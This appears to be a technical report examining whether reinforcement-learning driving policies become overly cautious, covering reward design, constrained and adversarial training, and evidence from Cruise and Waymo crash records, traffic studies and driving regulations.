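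Whether the simpler reward did better depended on the number of samples per update. With 256, Roach's reward gave a CARLA driving score of 34 out of 100 and the simple one gave 21. With 1,024, Roach's reward gave 2 and the simple one gave 38. The best results for the two rewards differ by only four points, less than the spread between training runs with Roach's reward. The simple reward's main advantage is that it still works with large updates, which make it practical to train on far more data. Increasing the training data from 10 million to 300 million samples, with larger updates, raised the score from 31 to 64.

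The next table shows the results on 36 routes of one to two kilometres with dangerous situations. A minimum-speed infraction means the car drove too slowly compared with the traffic around it.

| Driver | How it was made | Driving score | Route completion | Vehicle collision rate | Minimum-speed infraction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.18 | 7.67 |
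| CaRL | Simple reward | 64 | 82% | 0.36 | 1.71 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 0.43 | 3.18 |
| Roach | Hand-shaped reward | 22 | 77% | 2.42 | 7.12 |
| Think2Drive | Hand-shaped reward | 7 | 39% | 2.55 | 18.05 |

CaRL kept up with traffic better than both drivers with hand-shaped rewards and crashed much less, although it had far more training data than Roach. It drove 31% faster on average than PDM-Lite (16.4 against 12.5 km/h) but hit other vehicles twice as often. Jaeger and colleagues think PDM-Lite's slowness may help it avoid collisions. If so, some of its caution is worth the delay.

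CaRL's reward can favour risky driving. A crash halfway along the route scores up to 49 and a parked car scores zero, so the reward would fail Knox and colleagues' first test. On a one-kilometre training route, a car travelling at 10 metres per second earns 0.1 points per step, at ten steps per second. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99, the drive ahead is worth about 10 points. Merging at once with a crash risk of $q$ is worth about $10 - 11q$, while waiting one second for a safe gap is worth 9.04. A policy that maximises this reward would therefore accept a crash risk of up to nearly 9% to save one second.

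The collision forecast is the main protection against this. If a tight merge triggers it, the car's reward halves for the next 500 steps, so the merge is worth only about 5 points and waiting is better. But the forecast assumes other vehicles keep their speed, so it would fail to predict a collision with a driver who is about to accelerate and close the gap.

Jaeger and colleagues themselves saw aggressive driving when they trained the policy in nuPlan. Its scenes last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a car that had finished had no more reward to lose by crashing. The policy therefore hurried and took less care to avoid collisions. They added a bonus for each step without a fatal error, totaling up to 60 of the 100 points available. If a crash at the start forfeits every point, driving earns more on average than standing still safely at crash risks up to 40%, down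 from 99% without the bonus. The resulting policy scored 91.3 and completed 94% of the route with replayed traffic, and scored 90.6 and completed 91% with reactive traffic.

A stationary car could in principle collect the whole bonus. Jaeger and colleagues explain that this kind of incentive to stand still does little harm in nuPlan because the car starts each scene at the recorded human driver's speed, and replayed vehicles may run into it if it stops. When they added separate reward terms for comfort, speed compliance and time to collision, the nuPlan scores rose to 93.9 and 93.1. The same kind of reward made driving worse in CARLA because the policy got stuck standing still.

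CaRL's training included no adversary. Its reward would probably keep the policy moving against one, because covering 1% of the route makes up for the extra point lost in a crash. On a one-kilometre route that is ten metres, so the reward would also be a poor guide to which gaps are safe.

### Mixing in ordinary traffic

Another remedy is to let the policy practise in ordinary traffic as well. In the merge game, suppose a share $h$ of training episodes has a driver who always closes the gap, and in the rest the gap closes 2% of the time. If the car can't tell the two apart, its overall chance of a crash is

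$$q = h + 0.02(1-h)$$

Merging beats waiting as long as $q$ is below 0.27, so fewer than about 26% of episodes can be hostile. The exact share depends on the rewards. Mixing hostile episodes with others changes the objective from the worst case to a weighted average, and the developer has to choose the weights. A policy that can recognise a hostile driver early doesn't face this limit, because it can learn to wait for that driver and merge in front of others.

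Ordinary episodes also counter forgetting, one of the two explanations for the half-kilometre gap in ARC. But they leave less time to practise emergencies, and if they are replayed recordings, the other road users can't make room for the car.

### Staying close to a reference driver

Developers can also penalise the policy for departing from a reference policy, usually one that has learned from human driving. ARC's distillation loss did this for a single pedal. A common general form is

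$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single decision, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

with $Q(a)$ as the average return after action $a$. The policy starts from the reference's habits and shifts towards actions with higher returns. Applied once to the choice in the merge game between merging and waiting out the episode, with $\beta$ at 20, this gives the following chances of merging.

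| Reference policy | Adversary closes every gap | Gap closes 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Merges 90% of the time | 14% | 97% |
| Merges 1% of the time | 0.02% | 4% |

With a confident reference, the policy still sometimes merges against the adversary, which it would never do under the minimax objective alone, and each of those merges ends in a crash during training. If the reference is timid, the policy rarely merges even in ordinary traffic, where merging is the better choice. The penalty discourages departures from the reference's bad habits as well as its good ones. For example, it discourages leaving more room if the reference tailgates, and setting off from a standstill if the reference has the inertia problem.

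Reference policies are also least useful in emergencies, because people rarely crash or nearly crash in recorded driving. A developer can therefore apply the penalty only in ordinary episodes, where the reference is useful. *Beyond Policy Support* takes a related approach. It trains a policy on recordings and penalises it for straying from what the data support, with one penalty for the ego vehicle's own behaviour and another for its interactions. It keeps both penalties out of the reward, so a developer can adjust them without changing how heavily the reward penalises a crash.

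Recorded driving can even replace a progress reward. Jaeger and colleagues point to a system by Lu and others whose reward only penalized crashing and leaving the road. Under that reward, never moving would have been optimal if the surrounding traffic had reacted to the car. The policy learned to drive because it also imitated recordings, and because replayed vehicles, which do not react, would hit a stationary car.

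How closely a trained policy will match its reference's driving style is hard to predict. PlanT learned to imitate PDM-Lite, yet it had fewer than half as many minimum-speed infractions as PDM-Lite and more than twice as many collisions with vehicles. The developer therefore has to test the trained policy for excessive caution even if the reference showed none.

### Capping crashes instead of pricing them

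Li, Yuan and colleagues argue that a developer who treats safety as one reward among several will find it hard to balance against the others. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, treat it as a separate cost instead, and take account of how much risk people prefer. *Risk-Aware Multi-Agent Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle On-Ramp Merging* likewise makes safety a constraint that takes precedence over efficiency and comfort. In its basic form, constrained training solves

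$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the average return for progress, $J_C$ the average collision cost and $d$ the cap. The software turns this into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

If each crash counts as a cost of 1, the multiplier $\lambda$ is simply a crash penalty that the software adjusts during training. After the policy has learned for a while, the software updates it:

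$$\lambda \leftarrow \bigl[\lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr]_+$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the plus sign stops $\lambda$ from falling below zero. Suppose the cap is crashes in 1% of episodes and $\eta$ is 50. A policy that crashes in 9% of episodes raises $\lambda$ by 4 per update. If its crash rate drops to 0.5%, $\lambda$ falls by 0.25 per update, which increases the relative weight on progress. A policy that stays below the cap gains nothing from further caution, whereas a fixed penalty would keep rewarding that caution.

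The multiplier rises much faster than it falls, because a crash rate can exceed a 1% cap by many percentage points but can fall below it by at most one. A policy may therefore remain too cautious for some time after it has learned to drive safely. The cost also needs to cover more than crashes. Abouelazm and colleagues note that collision penalties give a drive full of near misses the same score as a comfortable one.

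A cap on the crash rate can still make the policy too cautious if the rate is measured against a worst-case adversary. In the merge game, a 2% limit allows the policy to merge every time in ordinary traffic, where 2% of gaps close, but at most 2% of the time against an adversary that closes every gap. If crashes that no driver could avoid occur in 4% of the episodes in which the car enters traffic, only a policy that often stays out can meet the limit, and $\lambda$ keeps rising until the car stays out often enough. Measuring the crash rate in ordinary traffic, or only in solvable scenarios, would avoid this.

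### Constrained drivers under attack

Fan and colleagues' method, IGCARL, combines constraints with their collision-seeking adversary, which alters the ego vehicle's observations rather than driving another vehicle. These observations are readings of the ego vehicle's own speed and heading and of the six nearest vehicles. At each step, the adversary picks a target acceleration for the ego policy, then searches for a small change to the readings that makes the policy choose it.

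The first constraint limits the estimated collision risk of the action the policy would choose from correct readings. The second keeps the action it chooses from altered readings close to the one it would choose from correct readings. The driving reward at each step is speed divided by maximum speed, minus 1 if there is a collision. The reward for two steps at normal speed exceeds the collision penalty, so the policy has little incentive to freeze.

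Fan and colleagues tested the method on left turns across oncoming traffic in the SUMO traffic simulator and reported average speed as well as success and collisions. In the table, SAC Lag is trained with a safety constraint but no adversary. DARRL is an earlier method that uses both.

| Method | Success, no attack | Speed, no attack | Success, strongest attack | Collisions, strongest attack | Speed, strongest attack |
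|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC Lag | 100% | 13.12 m/s | 4.8% | 92.3% | 12.33 m/s |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 12.78 m/s | 68.2% | 31.8% | 13.08 m/s |
| IGCARL | 100% | 12.57 m/s | 87.2% | 12.8% | 12.79 m/s |

The advertised 27.9% improvement in success over DARRL is relative, and the absolute gain is 19 percentage points. Under the weakest attack, IGCARL succeeded in 96.0% of runs, slightly less often than either of the other two. Without an attack, it was 4% slower than SAC Lag (the paper's text gives 2.5%), and neither crashed. By the definition used here, that is slight over-conservatism in ordinary traffic, though most developers would accept losing half a metre per second for the gain under strong attack. A few long waits might not show up in the average speed. The experiments don't include IGCARL without its constraints, so they can't show whether the constraints kept it fast or slowed it down.

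The training settings suggest that the collision multiplier $\lambda$ could hardly fall. The step size was 0.00005, the risk limit was 0.01, and training lasted at most 90,000 simulation steps. If $\lambda$ was updated once per step and the risk estimate stayed between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ could have risen by about 4.5 in total but fallen by no more than 0.045. Any caution learned from early crashes might therefore have lasted until the end of training.

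He, Lou and colleagues study merging from a slip road in *Robust decision making for autonomous vehicles at highway on-ramps*. Their adversary also doesn't control the other drivers. One part of it represents disturbances in the environment, such as a change in the road's grip, and another alters the car's observations to change its decisions as much as possible. The constraints don't cap collisions. They limit how far these attacks can shift the policy and its estimates of future reward, so a policy that already merges timidly without an attack could satisfy them.

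The researchers tested the method in mixed traffic at three densities. The abstract by He and colleagues reports that it was effective compared with competing methods, but gives no figures for collisions, speed or waiting time. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* combines a guarantee of collision safety with a similar adversary, which also disturbs observations and the environment's dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* has an adversarial driving environment, which is closer to hostile traffic, but uses it as a stress test for rare and hazardous encounters.

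## Whether timid driving is dangerous in real traffic

A car that brakes or stops unnecessarily can be hit from behind, a danger that many simulators leave out. In December 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating this risk in robotaxis from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), which opened the case, describes cars that may brake inappropriately hard or become immobilised. It covers an estimated 242 vehicles and lists three crashes and two injuries.

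### The Cruise investigation

NHTSA closed the case 20 months later. By then, it had data on 7,632 hard-braking events and had found that Cruise's cars contributed to ten crashes, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024). Four of those crashes injured vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians and cyclists.

That is one crash for about every 760 events, but the ratio is a poor measure of the danger of needless braking. NHTSA counted every event that passed certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so some of those stops may have prevented a crash. Needless braking is also harmless when nobody is following, so the risk must be higher than the average when another road user is close behind.

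In August 2024, Cruise filed a recall covering its whole US fleet and listed three circumstances in which a car might brake unexpectedly. The software might wrongly predict the path of a road user following closely, the sensors might become less precise because that road user was so near, or the software might react wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. In the first two, the road user whose closeness can trigger the braking is also the one most likely to hit the car.

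Cruise's remedy was to update its perception, prediction and planning software. Neither the recall notice nor NHTSA describes how Cruise trained its cars. The investigations and crash studies discussed here cover hesitation in deployed cars, but none ties it to worst-case training.

Carscoops, citing The Verge, reports that Cruise denied a recall was required and submitted data to NHTSA showing that its robotaxis braked unexpectedly less often than cars with human drivers. A lower frequency would count in Cruise's favour, but it doesn't establish how dangerous each event was. A following driver can often see why a human driver is about to brake, such as a changing traffic light, but can't see a risk that exists only in the robotaxi's software.

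NHTSA also investigated the same fleet for the opposite fault. In October 2023 it opened a second case into whether Cruise's cars used appropriate caution around pedestrians, according to ABC News' *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis*. It closed that case without further action, weeks after General Motors decided to shut down the business, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis*. Neither case proves that the cars were worse than human drivers. But frequent braking isn't evidence of safety, because a fleet can brake for risks that aren't there and still drive with too little caution around real ones.

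### What the driver behind can cope with

Suppose two cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 15 metres apart. The follower takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the leader also brakes at 6 m/s², the follower hits it at a relative speed of 9 metres per second. If the leader brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the gap never falls below 8 metres.

A needless stop is therefore much less dangerous when it is gentle. The follower in this example keeps a headway of only one second, and an insurer would probably blame that driver for the crash. But many people follow that closely, and the crash would not have happened if the leader had driven on. An automated car that tracks the traffic behind it could allow for close followers by braking early and gently, as *Vision Zero* recommends.

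### Rear-end crashes involving Waymo's cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest public record of driverless crashes. If timid braking were a serious danger, other drivers would probably hit its cars unusually often.

The most useful independent test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies had to send NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They merged duplicates, reducing 1,692 records to 977 incidents, then excluded incidents that were not actual crashes or that happened off public roads or under manual control.

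Companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 159 of 736, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving with nobody at the wheel. They compared these with police-reported crashes in the same cities, excluding motorways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human. They took Waymo's mileage, about 50 million miles, from the company's own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025).

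| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| All types | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

The first two rows count only crashes between two vehicles. The human rates in these rows are identical because every such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind.

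Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, 40% less often than the roughly 22 times expected at the rate for human-driven cars. The interval for the ratio of the two rates just includes 1, so the data are also consistent with equal rates, but a much higher rate for Waymo's cars is unlikely.

These figures also explain why people may think that Waymo's cars attract rear-end crashes. Other drivers hit the cars from behind six and a half times as often as the cars hit someone else, mostly because the cars rarely hit anyone.

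Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, compared with 169 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The difference is much larger for intersection crashes with an injury, with 15 compared with an expected 404. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

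The company does not separate crashes in which its car was in front from those in which it was behind. If the 13-to-2 split from the IIHS study also held here, about 76 of the 88 crashes would involve someone hitting a Waymo car from behind, against roughly 85 expected, a reduction of only about 10%. The split comes from just 15 crashes, and the two datasets use different definitions, but the estimate is still a reason not to treat the 48% reduction as evidence about needless braking.

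### Why the comparison cannot acquit or convict

A fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still have avoidable crashes caused by needless braking. Suppose such braking had caused four of the 13 rear-end crashes in the IIHS study. Without those four, other drivers would have hit Waymo's cars about 59% less often than human-driven ones, instead of 40%. To find such an effect, researchers would have to compare the same car with and without the timidity, as with the matched baseline described earlier.

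Automated cars may sometimes contribute to the crashes in which others hit them. Of 53 more serious front-to-rear crashes, from all companies together, Teoh and colleagues judged the automated vehicle to be the likely main contributor in seven (13%) and the striking vehicle in three (6%). So in at least four crashes, the automated car seems to have been mainly responsible without being the striking vehicle. Hard braking could explain that, but so could cutting in too closely.

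The study is also least informative about minor bumps, because the researchers set aside 209 of the 262 front-to-rear crashes as too minor for a person to report. If timid driving mainly causes low-speed bumps in queues, most of its effect would be among those 209. Waymo's figures suggest that many collisions are very minor, since 41% of the reported ones changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph.

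Nearly half of Waymo's 64 cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside, which lowers its injury count for a reason unrelated to driving. The roads also differed, with almost half of Waymo's crashes happening where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The overall reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers.

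According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so its competitors' crash rates are unknown and cannot be compared with those of human drivers. Waymo's good results therefore cannot be used to judge the safety of a more timid fleet run by another company.

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, *Nature Communications*, 2024) doesn't use mileage. It matches crashes of vehicles with automated systems to crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar circumstances. It reports that automated vehicles generally did better, but had 5.25 times the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk and about twice the odds while turning.

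When a study has data only on crashes, such odds describe which kinds of crash a fleet has, not how often it crashes per mile. For example, the front-to-rear share of Waymo's injury crashes is almost three times the human share, but the number of these crashes is about half of what one would expect from human drivers.

### Fault and prevention

Other people's mistakes seem to cause many of the crashes that remain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. A striking number of them involved serious errors by other drivers. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

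This is a fair defence against the claim that the cars drive badly, but a weaker one against the claim that they drive too timidly, because the driver who failed to stop is usually held at fault even if the car ahead had no reason to brake. To judge over-conservatism, investigators need to know whether a competent driver in the robotaxi's place would have braked at all. They can learn that from crash reports only if the reports record what the car was reacting to.

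In 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo car was standing still when the crash happened. It may have frozen, or it may have been waiting at a red light or in a queue, where a driver who hit it had failed to stop. Without the reason for each stop, we can't tell how many of these crashes involved freezing.

### Stopping in a live lane

NHTSA's findings on immobilised cars were milder than those on hard braking. None of the immobilisations it reviewed led to a crash or an injury. The agency concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops and how visible it is, which automatic hazard lights can improve. It did not report the number of immobilisations, so these findings cannot be used to estimate how often they lead to crashes or injuries.

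Where a car stops matters largely because of the speed of the traffic around it. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop from 11 metres per second (40 km/h), and 120 metres from 30 metres per second. For attentive drivers, a robotaxi halted on a city street is mainly a nuisance, but one halted just past a bend on a motorway may be hidden until it is too late to stop. Cruise's record comes from city streets, so it doesn't show that halting on a motorway is safe.

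Many stoppages also have causes other than an overcautious driving policy. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. The company blamed poor wireless connectivity caused by a music festival. A bolder policy would not have helped cars that had lost contact with their human supervisors.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 is harder to classify. It knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in the road. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker first. So many cars did this at once that the requests piled up. The outage triggered the stoppages, but the cars waited because Waymo had designed them to request approval in a situation that human drivers were handling by themselves.

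Such a stop counts as hesitation if the car had enough information to go safely but waited anyway, though not if its sensors had failed. Either way, the stop would not be evidence of worst-case training, because a rule about when to ask for help is not something a policy learns by training against an adversary.

Staying put can also be the safest thing to do. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to avoid blocking traffic, but penalising every stop in a live lane would encourage it even after a crash, so the penalty needs an exception for crashes.

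### Blocking emergency vehicles

A stopped car can do harm without a collision if it delays an ambulance or a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department complained repeatedly in 2023 that robotaxis were getting in its way. In one case that August, the department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise replied that one of the cars had soon moved away and that there was room to pass the other.

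Nobody established that the delay caused the death, and such cases cannot be settled from crash statistics, which do not record ambulance delays. A city could measure the effect by recording how long each obstruction lasted and comparing the ambulance's journey time with those of similar trips. Without those records, a fleet that stopped more readily might lower its crash rate but delay emergency services, and the published figures would show only the lower crash rate.

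The right response to a siren also depends on context. Human drivers usually pull over, but at a red light or in a narrow street they sometimes have to creep forward to open a path. A policy that has learned to stop whenever it is unsure will stop even when it needs to move out of the way. The remedy is to train it on approaching emergency vehicles and reward it specifically for clearing the way, because a general reward for progress doesn't teach this.

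### Joining fast traffic too slowly

Merging slowly can be more dangerous than waiting on the slip road. Suppose traffic moves at 30 m/s and the nearest car in the lane is 60 metres behind the merging car. If the merging car enters at 25 m/s and holds that speed, a driver behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds can avoid a collision by braking at about 0.24 m/s², which is hardly more than lifting off the accelerator. If it enters at 15 m/s, the driver has to brake at 3 m/s² with the same reaction time. A driver who looks away for four seconds would hit the slower car.

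Timidity can indirectly make a merge more dangerous. A policy that slows down on the slip road to look for a safer gap has less road left to build up speed. If it then merges anyway, the difference between its speed and the traffic's is larger than if it had accelerated from the start and entered the same gap.

The crash comparisons for Waymo cannot show whether slow driving is dangerous on high-speed roads. IIHS excluded motorways and freeways, and Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets. The company only began taking passengers on freeways in late 2025. The evidence must therefore come from human drivers, and the most famous source is more than sixty years old.

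### The claim that slow drivers crash more

In 1964, David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads published *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*. He compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers in crashes with the speeds of ordinary traffic on the same kind of road. Crash involvement followed a U-shaped curve, lowest near the average speed and rising steeply on both sides. Drivers far below the average appeared to be at least as likely to crash as those far above it.

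The speeds of the crashed cars were estimates from accident reports, but the speeds of the other cars were measured with instruments. White and Nelson showed in 1970 that errors in such estimates can produce a U-shape by themselves. Suppose that speeds on a road average 90 km/h with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, and that speed has no effect on crashes. If the estimates for crashed cars have random errors with a standard deviation of also 10 km/h, the recorded speeds of those cars will vary more than the speeds of the traffic. Drivers going 25 km/h below the average would then seem almost five times as likely to crash as drivers at the average.

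Solomon's slow drivers also included people slowing down to turn or pulling out of side roads, which is risky for reasons other than low speed. West and Dunn reported in 1971 that much of the excess crash risk at low speeds disappeared when they left out turning vehicles. A hesitant car also has to turn and pull out, so this criticism weakens the case against driving steadily at a low speed more than the case against hesitating at junctions.

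Later work with better measurements did not find the higher risk for slow drivers shown in the U-shaped curve. Kloeden, McLean and colleagues reconstructed the speeds of cars in injury crashes in Adelaide in the 1990s and compared them with the measured speeds of other cars at the same places. In areas with a 60 km/h limit, the risk roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit, and driving below the limit did not noticeably raise it. They studied cars travelling freely, so their results apply to a car that cruises a little slowly but not to one that stops and starts.

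Driving at 50 km/h in a 60 km/h zone therefore probably does not make a robotaxi dangerous. This conclusion does not extend to a car travelling at half the speed of motorway traffic, for which neither Solomon's curve nor the Adelaide studies provide firm numbers.

### What lower speed prevents

Speed also affects how bad a crash is, which is the strongest argument for cautious driving. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 40 km/h has less than half the energy of the same car at 60 km/h. Tefft estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian struck by a car in the United States has an average risk of death of 10% at 37 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h.

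The crashes involving automated cars in the IIHS study follow the same pattern, though in overall severity rather than deaths. The researchers judged 14% of crashes worth reporting to the police when the automated car was stationary, compared with about 43% when it was moving at 11 to 44 mph. Part of the difference comes from the types of crash, since a stationary car doesn't hit others head-on.

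A slow fleet could therefore have more crashes and still injure fewer people. Suppose a timid policy increased a fleet's minor rear-end crashes from 20 to 40 a year and reduced its serious crashes with pedestrians from four to two. The total would rise from 24 to 42, but most people would accept 20 more minor crashes to avoid two serious ones. This holds only if the caution prevents serious crashes, and braking hard when there is no hazard causes more rear-end crashes without preventing any injuries.

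### Overtaking and cutting in

Other drivers respond to a slow car by passing it. Hauer pointed out in 1971 that a driver near the middle of the speed range has the fewest encounters with others, since someone slower is overtaken more and someone faster overtakes more. The number of cars that catch up with a slow one per kilometre is

$$n = k\,\frac{v-u}{u}$$

where $u$ is the speed of the slow car, $v$ the speed of the others and $k$ the number of cars per kilometre travelling in the same direction. With ten cars per kilometre at 90 km/h, a car at 80 km/h has 1.25 vehicles catching up with it in each kilometre. At 60 km/h the number is five. On a road with one lane each way, every one of them must either queue or cross into oncoming traffic.

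When a cautious car leaves a large following gap, drivers in the next lane tend to move into it. The cautious car then drops back and opens another gap. A policy that has learned to react strongly to each car that cuts in may therefore brake more often than one that keeps a normal distance. The danger depends on how hard it brakes.

Crash records systematically miss part of this effect. Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touched its car, to match police data, which also leave out vehicles that nobody touched. If a driver overtakes a slow robotaxi and hits an oncoming car, neither dataset assigns the crash to the robotaxi. Matching the datasets this way is reasonable, but it hides this harm for both slow human drivers and slow robotaxis. Researchers would need video or traffic data from around the car to find it.

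### Cars that always give way

Timid cars also change how other people behave. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball treated an encounter between a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each wants the other to give way. A pedestrian who steps in front of a human driver runs some risk that the driver isn't looking or won't stop. If the car is certain to stop, that risk disappears, so Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to cross whenever they liked.

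The effect on the car grows quickly with the number of people. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per second and the car needs $T$ seconds without one to get past. Its average wait is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda T}-\lambda T-1}{\lambda}$$

If the car needs a six-second gap between pedestrians, it waits about 4 seconds on average when 10 people cross per minute, 13 seconds at 20 per minute and 74 seconds at 40. A human driver would edge forward until someone held back. A car that never does this depends on pedestrians being patient or kind enough to let it through.

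Fox, Camara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed game in 2018. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, they argued that a car known always to yield makes no progress, and that it needs a credible threat for pedestrians to take it seriously. The threat could be something merely unpleasant, such as a loud horn or an intrusion into the pedestrian's personal space, rather than a collision.

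People exploit machines that yield, like the diner who kept stepping in front of Trautman's robot. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis in protest by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. These examples show that some people will do this for fun or for a cause, but not how many commuters would do it to save time.

Exploitation mainly causes delay, and Millard-Ball thought it might benefit cities by making streets friendlier to pedestrians. It becomes dangerous when road users cannot tell which cars will stop. A pedestrian who is used to robotaxis stopping may step out in front of a similar-looking car with a human driver, who may not react in time. Drivers who cut in front of robotaxis would take a similar risk if they did the same to other cars.

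A fixed policy of yielding becomes less safe as people learn that the car keeps giving way and become bolder around it. Training against a worst-case adversary doesn't capture this process, because the adversary attacks from the start regardless of what the car has done before. Developers could study the effect by simulating road users who adjust to the car's behavior over many encounters.

### Rules against hesitation

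Licensing authorities have long treated excessive caution as a driving fault. British driving examiners mark "undue hesitation" under "progress", for example when a learner lets safe gaps pass at a roundabout. A learner can pass with a few minor faults of this kind, but one serious fault means failure. British prosecutors also list unnecessarily slow driving and braking without good cause as examples of driving without reasonable consideration for others.

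California's vehicle code forbids driving so slowly that it blocks the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safety or the law requires it. This report's definition of over-conservatism also excludes necessary caution, and in both cases it is hard to decide whether the caution was necessary.

UN Regulation No. 157 is an international rule for automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When such a system has to stop the car by itself, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and must switch on the hazard lights. These requirements address two of the dangers in the Cruise case, hard braking and poor visibility, but they still allow the car to stop in its lane.

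Under broader UN guidelines from 2024, automated driving systems should adapt to the surrounding traffic, for instance by not disrupting its flow. This is closer to the British examiner's standard, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it without a numerical limit. A limit on refused gaps or waiting time, measured against human drivers in the same place, would be easier to check.

### Making robotaxis more assertive

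Waymo has moved away from its early caution. In late 2025, the Wall Street Journal and other newspapers described its cars as changing lanes more readily and waiting less for others. The company said it wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because a very passive car disrupts traffic in a busy city.

The change was a natural experiment that could have shown whether timid driving is dangerous, if Waymo had published crash rates for the same streets immediately before and after it. Waymo's cumulative figures combine years of different software, cities and traffic, so they cannot isolate the effect. They show that injury crashes remained well below the human benchmark through June 2026, which is some evidence that less hesitation did not make the cars much less safe.

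Assertive driving has its own risks. In 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo's cars for passing stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software. Nobody has shown that the push for more assertive driving caused those errors. But waiting is the right choice behind a stopped school bus, so a developer who tunes a car to wait less has to test separately that it still waits there.
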